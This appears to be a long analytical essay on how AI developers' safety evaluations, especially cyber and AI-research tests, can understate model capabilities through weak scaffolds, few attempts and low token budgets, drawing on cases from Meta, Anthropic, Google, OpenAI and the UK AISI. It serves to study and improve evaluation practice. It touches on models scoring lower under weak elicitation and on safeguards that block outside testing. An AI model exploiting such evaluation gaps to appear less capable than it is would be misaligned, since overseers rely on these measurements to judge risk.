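Both had assumed that the upgraded mode was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold, but it ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released separately later that month. The newer model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so most of the rise from 45.1% to 84.6% probably came from the model, and Deep Think added only about 7.5 points. This strengthens Calvin's complaint, because Google had in effect given customers a new model inside Deep Think before it published safety results for that model in any mode.

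### What the later Deep Think tests found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the promised results. Google had run a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", so this time it mainly tested the higher-compute mode instead of relying on the ordinary one as a proxy. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds in every area except cybersecurity, where it reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold.

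On the machine learning research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think averaged 1.27, where 1 is the score of a reference solution written by a person. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google did not publish the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model scored. It also gave no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, which would have shown how much the mode contributed.

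Cybersecurity is the only field in which Google reported on the new model both with and without Deep Think. After accounting for computing costs, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode. Even with a lot of compute, its results did not suggest that it was more capable.

One likely explanation is the scoring rule. In its Gemini 3 Pro tests, Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. If it used a similar rule here, the ordinary mode already had many tries, and the same money would buy far more of them than in Deep Think. An attacker would probably also spend the money on more tries in the ordinary mode. For hacking, this result supports the view that testing the ordinary mode well can substitute for testing the stronger one. It provides little evidence about biology, where answers are harder to check and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an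 alert that the ordinary model had not.

Google published the cybersecurity comparison without numbers. Mowshowitz thought the brief summary "way better than nothing" but a very poor precedent for a frontier model. The Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card had given the number of attempts and the tasks solved at each difficulty level, so readers could judge the elicitation.

### Gemini 4

Google showed its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It opened Argon to everyone on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists an update to Argon's card on the same day.

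Google's summaries of the Gemini 4 launches promote the models and don't mention Deep Think. The documentation of a newer model, Carbon, is a more pressing concern. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. In a version of the list that runs to 5 November, the only entry dated after Argon's is for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, not Carbon. Google may have published Carbon's safety results elsewhere or added them later. But when a company advertises a model's lead in cybersecurity, it should publish a safety result for the same model alongside that claim.

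### Grok 4 Heavy and Grok 4.20

xAI's headline score for Grok 4 Heavy was 50.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with tools. Google's Deep Think card lists the ordinary Grok 4 at 25.4% on the exam without tools. The two figures differ in the mode, the tools and the set of questions, so the gap doesn't measure what Heavy adds.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, the month after the launch. In its opening description, xAI credits Grok 4's reasoning and tool use with new leading results on academic and industry benchmarks, and does not distinguish the ordinary mode from Heavy. A biology or hacking result given simply for "Grok 4" therefore can't be assumed to apply to the mode that earned the highest scores. Google had published its Deep Think results at release, in a card that named the tested mode and explained how it differed from the product.

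xAI was clearer about configurations in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026. It distinguishes two ways of running the model, one of them with a single agent, and assesses its capabilities in weapons-related science, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI attributes the model's leading benchmark results partly to its "multi-agent capabilities". A safety test with only one agent would leave out part of the system that xAI was advertising, so each dangerous capability score needs a label showing which mode produced it.

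## Safety tests rerun with better settings

Published documents can show that a developer used weaker settings for a safety test than for a launch score, but they rarely show how much the weaker settings lowered the safety test score. To measure that, someone has to repeat the safety test with better settings or score the same kind of work under a different rule. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, gathered three such cases in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. They involve hacking tests that Meta designed, a set of AI research tasks that both Anthropic and METR used, and a Google DeepMind test that the company scored twice.

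### Meta's hacking tests and Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta released its first Llama 3 models and published a suite of security tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). One part tested whether a model could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. Meta generated most of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers.

Some of these programs had a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program copies its input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the input's length. An input that is too long overwrites the data next to that block. A model got half marks if its input changed a target value at all, and full marks if it changed the value to one in the required range.

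Bhatt and colleagues at Meta ran models from Meta, OpenAI and others at their default settings and averaged the scores over several attempts. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. They concluded that current models had some way to go on the benchmark and weren't "likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense". This amounts to ruling out a dangerous capability, though Meta made the claim about the industry's models in general and didn't tie it to a capability threshold.

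Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected to the settings. Meta's prompt contained a whole source file and asked for only the answer, so the model could not reason in writing first. The model also had no way to test inputs and see the results, which is how human security researchers work.

Their own system, Naptime, encouraged the model to reason at length and gave it tools to look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for calculations, watch the program run in a debugger, and submit an answer for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They then compared Naptime with Meta's prompt on the buffer overflow tests.

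| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper and 1.00 within ten attempts in Naptime. Stein-Perlman cites this rise from 5% to 100% against Meta. But GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model, and Glazunov and Brand published no Naptime result for any Llama model.

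Extra attempts alone explain little of the gain. Even with 20 attempts at Meta's prompt, every success earned only half marks, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at around 0.50. Most of the gain came from the reasoning and the tools, but Naptime introduced them together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

The same tools barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results. Glazunov and Brand thought that smaller models struggled to chain so many tool calls together. They also noticed that neither Meta nor they had told the model in the prompt that it had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to explain this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. So a developer who measures the gain from a scaffold on one model can't assume that the next model will gain the same amount.

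A second class of tests, on more advanced memory flaws, showed a smaller gain. The top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of that rise had nothing to do with how the model worked. Glazunov and Brand added a program that detects memory errors reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that many of the test programs could be crashed easily in a way Meta had not intended.

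With the easy crash removed and the error detector in place, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with Meta's prompt and 0.32 in Naptime when given one attempt. Given 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than with Meta's prompt. The twentyfold improvement on buffer overflows is therefore an extreme result, even within this study.

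It is also not an upper bound, because Glazunov and Brand did not search thoroughly for the best settings. On the original version of the advanced tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.60 to 0.68 with 40 attempts instead of 20, and to 0.76 with 20 attempts of up to 32 steps each.

The rerun showed that models could do far better on one part of Meta's benchmark without any further training, but not that they could disrupt real attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work. Meta's tests always contain a flaw and a known route for input to reach the program, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

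Meta's conclusion was probably right in 2024, but its tests gave little support for it. High scores on the tests would also have been poor evidence of danger. Bhatt and colleagues had written that a model that could reliably solve such tests would have made a significant breakthrough in exploiting flaws. GPT-4 Turbo did reliably solve one class of them, but the security researchers who got it to do so saw no breakthrough.

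### Meta's response and the launch of Llama 3.1

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a model with 405 billion parameters, along with a new round of security tests. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that Naptime had shown how tools and scaffolding could improve results. They still used simple prompting to test whether models could exploit flaws, and said they planned to explore the alternatives in future work.

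On these tests, Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which Meta described as incremental progress. One reason the paper gives for doubting that models could find flaws in real software is that they would need to use feedback from program analysis tools, which it describes as beyond current models. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo had just used a debugger successfully, although only on small programs.

Meta also tested Llama 3 as an independent hacking agent. The model could run commands on one computer, see the results and try to break into another. In 85 runs it found open ports and sometimes identified flaws, but none of its attempts to exploit them worked. Wan and colleagues judged the risk to be low. They listed as a limitation that they had not tried prompting methods such as chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before acting. They also warned that attackers who put more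 work into prompts, fine-tuning or scaffolds might have more success.

Meta did use chain of thought when it advertised the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which Meta's Llama Team published on the same day, gives these settings for Llama 3 405B:

| Test | Reasoning before answering | Other settings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | Yes | No worked examples | 88.6% |
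| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | Yes | 5 worked examples | 73.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 8 worked examples | 96.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Yes | No worked examples | 73.8% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | Yes | No worked examples | 51.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Not specified | No worked examples, 1 attempt | 89.0% |

This is a clear mismatch of the kind that would make a model look both capable and safe. Chain of thought takes almost no extra effort, and Meta already used it routinely. The launch settings were not extravagant, though. Meta counted only one attempt on its programming tests, and the model scored 87.3% on MMLU with five worked examples and no reasoning, only 1.3 points less than with reasoning.

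Meta's launch results also suggest that Llama 3 might have benefited from a scaffold like Naptime. On a function-calling benchmark, Llama 3 405B scored 88.5%, about the same as GPT-4's 88.3%, so it was not obviously too weak at using tools. Underestimating the model's capabilities mattered more for Meta than for OpenAI or Google because Meta published the weights. Anyone could add a scaffold or fine-tune the model, and Meta could not switch off access.

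The best evidence for Meta's low-risk rating came from a study in which 62 employees, half of them hacking experts, attempted one hacking challenge without Llama 3 and a similar one with its help. Participants wrote their own prompts instead of using a fixed one, so they could correct some of the model's failures as they went. Novices completed 22% more stages with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results varied so much between people that only a large effect would have been detectable. Each challenge also lasted just an hour, and participants used the model in a chat window without special tools.

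### Two scores for Claude on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks from METR. In each task, the model does a piece of machine learning engineering, and a score of 1 means it matched a reference solution written by a person. Anthropic used some of the tasks in early 2025 to test whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could greatly speed up AI research.

According to Stein-Perlman, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, and its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

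Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR’s reported scores". Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed there might be a good reason and asked the company to explain. The testers could have differed in their scaffolds, time limits, hardware or number of attempts. If METR took the best of several runs and Anthropic took an average, for example, much of the gap would come from the scoring rule. Naptime's tests isolated some of these effects because the same people ran both set-ups, but the RE-Bench comparison doesn't isolate any of them.

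The gap is troubling because Anthropic's description of its methods sounds thorough. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described much the same elicitation for autonomy as it later did for Claude 4, including refined prompts and self-reflection. A reader could reasonably have expected scores close to the best available. A list of techniques is evidently weak evidence of how well they worked, and a comparison with an outside tester's score on the same tasks is much better evidence.

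The same system card describes stronger elicitation for biology. Anthropic used best-of-n sampling and extended thinking in all its biology evaluations, and a helpful-only model when one was available. The description of the autonomy tests doesn't mention best-of-n. At launch, Anthropic also advertised science and mathematics scores obtained by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer each question 256 times and a scoring model pick one answer.

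A better RE-Bench score might not have changed Anthropic's decision about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic relied mainly on software tasks and used RE-Bench as additional evidence. The model solved 23% of the hard SWE-bench problems, against a threshold of 50%. Anthropic later relied mainly on software tasks for the Claude 4 checkpoint too.

The gap on RE-Bench affects how far to trust the 23% on SWE-bench, since Anthropic described one approach to elicitation for all the autonomy tests. If better settings had improved the SWE-bench result by the same factor, the model would have scored about 56% and crossed the threshold. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor on a different kind of task. But the 27-point margin below the threshold is much less reassuring given that the measured gap on RE-Bench, another autonomy test, was 30 points.

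PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, an automated summary of METR's later tests, reports that the model performed comparably to human experts on some RE-Bench tasks when it had enough time. METR found no dangerous autonomous capabilities. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic's score greatly understated the model's ability on these tasks, but METR's tests still give some support to Anthropic's conclusion about danger.

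### Counting one attempt or several

According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, based on a single attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

A small number of attempts can produce a jump like that. If 0.15 were the success rate on every task, eight attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 73%. This is only an illustration, because Google's score may not have been a simple success rate. On tasks that give partial credit, taking the best of several runs also raises the score, especially when results vary widely from run to run.

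For AI research, the higher score, from several attempts, is usually more relevant. A researcher who asks a model to make a program faster can run all the results and keep the fastest, without needing an answer key or a second model to pick the best one. The single-attempt score is still useful for judging whether someone could leave the model to work alone, because a model that needs several tries at every step may never finish a long project.

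Anthropic once planned to score its autonomy tests in this more generous way. Stein-Perlman quotes an earlier document in which the company intended to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to a much higher one without much difficulty. Under this rule, an occasional success is a warning that better elicitation or a little more training would soon raise the success rate.

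The choice could have decided the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the model had a 23% chance of solving each hard SWE-bench problem, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in ten tries. The score would have stayed at 23% if it solved only the same problems every time. Anthropic's 50% threshold lies between the two. The company might reasonably have chosen a higher threshold for a ten-try rule, but for a fair test it would have had to do so before seeing the results.

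OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models more than one attempt on some AI research tasks, though Stein-Perlman writes that they allowed only one. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported the best run on several tasks in one of its research suites. OpenAI had counted medals won within ten attempts when it tested o1 on machine learning contests, and it also allowed several attempts in its hacking tests.

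### Which conclusions the reruns overturned

All three reruns or rescorings produced much higher numbers. They differ in what the original number was supposed to prove.

| Case | Original score | Later score | Known changes | Effect on the safety conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 1.00 | Reasoning, tools, ten attempts | Removed much of the support for it, but didn't show it was false |
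| RE-Bench subset, Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR, measured earlier) | Not published | None known |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Several attempts counted | None known |

None of these cases shows that a developer cleared a dangerous model. In Meta's case, Stein-Perlman writes that the model did not have dangerous hacking capabilities but that Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong". That criticism is fair for the exploitation tests but too harsh if it covers all of Meta's evidence, since the study with employees did not rely on the prompt that Naptime replaced.

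Scores were low in the other two cases. Anthropic based its rule-out mainly on a different test. Google had not published the score at which it would have become concerned, so outsiders couldn't tell whether 0.72 was close to it. Google later judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 1.27 on Google's research tasks, was below its alert threshold for AI research. If the scores and thresholds are at all comparable, 0.72 would not have triggered an alert either.

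Stein-Perlman's complaint is mostly about missing thresholds. He argues that companies publish strong-looking results and then declare their models safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for instance, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not say how it concluded that the model was still below its High level. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it called one set of biology questions too easy to rule anything out. For the Claude 4 models, Stein-Perlman writes, Anthropic reported only that they were below the threshold on the same test.

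Weak elicitation is harder to assess when a developer doesn't say what score would change its mind. If the developer names a threshold, such as 50%, outsiders can ask whether better settings might push the score past it. Without a threshold, even a measured gap as large as the one on RE-Bench has no clear consequence.

Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. He still concludes that, overall, the models' true capabilities are substantially stronger than reported. His examples show that large gaps can occur, including at companies with experienced testers, but not how large the typical gap is, because he chose bad cases.

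Readers' responses to the post differed. One wrote that the companies' hacking results were certainly too low, because Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown flaws in software and the commenter was reporting some. The comment gives no details, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, though, it shows that the model can find such flaws, however many tests it failed.

Another reader defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out much of what makes a person useful in real work, such as long-term memory and learning on the job. A model could therefore do very well on a test and still be of limited help to an attacker, which would make weak elicitation less important. The argument has some force. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, got a perfect score in Naptime but was still not a useful security researcher. But the argument also undermines the tests as evidence of safety.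 The same reader could not see why Anthropic considered one of its Claude 4 models potentially dangerous and the other not if the tests meant so little.

A third reader suggested linking the two kinds of benchmark, so that a model reaching a certain score on an advertised test would count as capable of the corresponding harm. This reader thought companies have an obvious bias towards scoring high on capability tests and low on risk tests. Meta's use of step-by-step reasoning fits that suspicion. The Google case fits it less well, because Google itself replaced a low score on a safety test with one almost five times as high.

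### Scaffolds and tests of behaviour

Most of the evidence on scaffolds concerns what a model is able to do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how a model behaves, measuring bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It didn't test whether a model could help build a weapon or break into a network, so it neither supports nor undermines any developer's rule-out claim.

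Gringras ran six leading models from February 2026 both directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. In the first scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second uses several agents. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers.

The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of this drop seems to be an artifact of the set-up. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually didn't pass the answer options to the workers, which then answered as if the question were open-ended.

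Changing the format had a large effect even without a scaffold. On the same sycophancy questions, models scored 19.6 points better when they answered freely than when they chose from options. On MMLU, which Gringras included as a comparison, they scored 9.2 points worse with free answers. A model graded the free answers and a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps reflect the grading method as well as the format.

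The averages don't show how widely results differed between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing each configuration separately. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, but the main map-reduce finding held up without that model's results.

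OpenAI uses ordinary GPT-5 results as proxies for the behaviour of its Pro mode. The small average effects of the multi-agent scaffold give this practice some support, although that scaffold may work quite differently from Pro. Because the results differed between models, OpenAI has reason to check the assumption on at least a few behavioural tests for each new model.

In a capability test, the highest score from a fair set-up is the best estimate of what a determined user could achieve. Behaviour tests have no equivalent maximum, because a model that is honest in one scaffold and sycophantic in another has both tendencies, and which one matters depends on how people use the model.

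### Repeating tests on released models

METR now publishes the logs of its runs, so others can rescore some of them without access to the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses these logs to give a pass rate for each model on the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 97% of its runs. Opus 4.5, a few months older, passed 62%, and Grok 4 passed 44%.

These are pass rates, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores of 0.21 and 0.51. Opus 4.6 is so close to the maximum on RE-Bench that better settings could hardly raise its score. A developer would need harder tasks to show that a newer model falls short of a human researcher.

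Outsiders have a harder time rerunning hacking and biology tests because developers now put safeguards around the models they sell. Glazunov and Brand had GPT-4 Turbo write attack programs and reported no trouble with refusals. If someone repeated the experiment on a 2026 flagship model, a filter might block the requests. Or an older model might answer them in the flagship's place, as happened in some of Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5.

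The problem existed on a smaller scale in 2024, when Bhatt and colleagues warned that closed systems such as GPT-4 might contain extra safeguards, which would make comparisons with open-weight models unfair. Outside testers often can't see how a safeguard works or when it has affected a response, so they can't easily adjust a low score to account for refusals.

When outsiders rerun safety tests on a released product, they are much better placed to disprove a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability than to confirm it. To confirm it, they need a version without safeguards, which Anthropic has provided in some cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gave experts from the consulting firm Deloitte both the standard model and a helpful-only version, and they spent three days testing how much each could help with biological weapons.

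## Attempts and compute in cyber safety tests

Meta's 2024 hacking tests used a short prompt and no tools, and the Naptime rerun showed how much this setup understated the models' ability. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability with much more generous settings, allowing more attempts, and in one test more working time, than developers usually allow on the coding benchmarks they advertise. So developers don't always use more generous settings for launch benchmarks than for safety tests.

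### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.5

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity but below Critical. Under its policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI ran four tests of its own.

| Test | Attempts | What counted | GPT-5.5's result |
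|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 16 per challenge | Pass@12 | Close to the maximum |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in real web applications) | 3 per task | Pass@1 | Slightly above earlier models |
| Simulated networks | 16 per network | At least one success | 14 of 15 networks |
| VulnLMP (flaws in widely used software) | Many parallel lines of work, some lasting days | A working attack, confirmed by a separate check | None at the Critical level |

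A hacking challenge that GPT-5.5 solved once in 16 runs would count as 75% solved under the standard estimate of pass@12, and one it solved twice would count as 95% solved. OpenAI wrote that it took the score over "the best set of rollouts", which may mean that it picked the best 12 runs. In that case, a single success would earn full credit.

The rule for simulated networks was just as lenient. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a network about 81% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would pass more than half the time.

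VulnLMP is OpenAI's most open-ended hacking test. In it, GPT-5.5 had the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and a scaffold that could run many investigations in parallel. The model found promising flaws but didn't turn any into a complete working attack. OpenAI relied on this test in particular to conclude that GPT-5.5 was below its Critical threshold for cyber capability.

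Developers usually test coding on a smaller scale. Their launch scores generally measure success on a single attempt, though OpenAI later advertised a score for success within four attempts for GPT-6 Astra on one software benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that published tests usually allow up to about 7.3 million tokens per task on Terminal-Bench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI may have used other limits when it launched GPT-5.5.

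The cyber tests clearly allowed more attempts than the launch benchmarks did. But outsiders can't compare the compute behind a single attempt, because OpenAI published no token limits for its own hacking tests and did not say how many agents VulnLMP used.

### Stricter settings in the same card

On CVE-Bench, OpenAI reported pass@1, averaged over three runs, instead of counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. It also withheld the applications' source code and any description of the flaws, and it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems. OpenAI said it wanted to measure consistency because an attacker who needs many tries spends more and is easier to detect. That is a good reason to report pass@1, but it wouldn't justify reporting only pass@1 if the score were needed to rule out an ability. It wasn't needed for that here, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5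 as High and used other tests to rule out Critical.

OpenAI published no GPT-5.5 Pro result for the simulated networks. This is harder to defend than its decision to skip Pro on the nearly saturated hacking challenges, because the ordinary mode failed all 16 attempts at one network and Pro might have succeeded.

The generous testing was also limited to cybersecurity. OpenAI graded only one answer to each of the 20 internal research problems it used to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, although anyone using a model for research could ask more than once.

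Anthropic's hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview, described in a system card dated 7 April 2026, also used modest settings. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cybersecurity results, Anthropic used the default effort level and turned extended thinking off, though the model had a tool for reasoning between steps. Mythos Preview still solved all 35 challenges it was given from a public set of 40, with a pass@1 of 100%. Better settings could not have raised that score, and Anthropic was not using it to show that the model was weak.

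### Scores that were still rising at the limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-5.5 before its release, using one version close to the final model and another that refused less. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hacking challenges and 100 million on simulated networks. On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on one attempt and 90.5% within five. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

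According to OpenAI's system card, AISI said that scores were still improving up to both limits. The 50-million limit is three times the largest usual limit for SWE-Bench Pro and almost seven times the one for Terminal-Bench. A test's limit can therefore be much higher than a launch benchmark's and still be too low to measure a model's full ability.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the effect of larger limits across fields. They gave up to 12 models five attempts at each task. A model that ran out of working memory could continue from a summary of its earlier work.

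| Benchmark | Usual upper limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain, or trend at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
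| AISI's hacking challenges | Not given | 50 million | All ten models still rising |
| AISI's corporate network | Not given | 100 million | Three of five models still rising |

On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token limit hardly changed the scores, so a typical launch score already reflects most of what can be gained by simply raising the limit. Raising it helps more in hacking, perhaps because a model can check its own progress and recover from mistakes over a long period. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models, found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special technical skill from the operator.

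A curve described as "still rising" can be nearly flat. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as rising if its slope over the last doubling of tokens was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, which means a gain of about 0.3 points in that doubling would qualify. At that rate, a thousand times more compute would add only three points, so a safety report needs to give the slope as well as the direction.

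Two models stopped improving on the corporate network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview probably stopped because it had already completed most of the steps.

### AISI's work on test budgets

AISI had warned about small token budgets before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reported on tests it had run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Until November 2025, extra budget had rarely helped, because models lost track of what they were doing. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

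AISI also found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points. Further gains therefore cost more as the limit rises, but costs started low. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at a very low token limit because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can use the lowest point to find the limit that gives an attacker the best value, though a determined attacker might pay more for a valuable target.

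A low token limit can still be useful for comparing models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose and stated that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. It would be a mistake to treat a score designed for comparison as an upper bound on capability.

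The same post gives a second result for GPT-5.5 on the corporate network, three successes in ten attempts instead of one. AISI did not explain the change. It could be due to chance alone, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate.

In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a leading model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed the corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed with a limit of 10 million.

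AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. Models use thousands of tokens on one-minute tasks, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long tasks. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most relevant to severe harm. AISI now tests leading models at several limits and is working on "minimum informative budgets", set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its compute grows.

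### What a rising curve means for a rule-out claim

A score that is still rising when the test stops can support a rule-out claim only if the remaining rise is too small to matter. Suppose a model scores y at the tester's limit B and gains s points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If an attacker can afford a larger limit A, the expected score is about

y + s × log₁₀(A/B)

This has to stay below the threshold.

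AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase. If the threshold were 50%, about 13 times more compute, or some 650 million tokens per attempt, would erase the 20-point margin. If costs grew in proportion, a run would cost around $130, which almost any criminal group could pay. The formula is only a guide, because a curve can flatten at any point and no score can exceed 100%.

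More attempts also make a success more likely. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, it will fail 16 times in a row about 72% of the time, and the tester will record a failure. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. At the usual 95% confidence level, sixteen failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 17%. That result is useful if attackers get a few tries before someone notices them, but much less useful if they can practise on their own copy of the target.

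McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten because of a limit on turns or badly managed memory, so a flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit. They used only simple, general methods, so a better scaffold might have raised the scores further.

AISI's rising curves did not directly undermine OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 was below Critical, because the corporate network had no active defences and Critical concerns well-defended targets. VulnLMP was more relevant to that claim, but OpenAI did not publish how the results changed with compute. OpenAI argued that the model had searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads to pursue. If so, a wider search would have helped little, though a larger budget might still have made up for some of the poor judgement by letting the model follow every lead.

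OpenAI's conclusion applied to its best model for a little over four months, until it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks.

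Later evidence suggests that the new model made the difference and that OpenAI had been right about the older ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, completed none.

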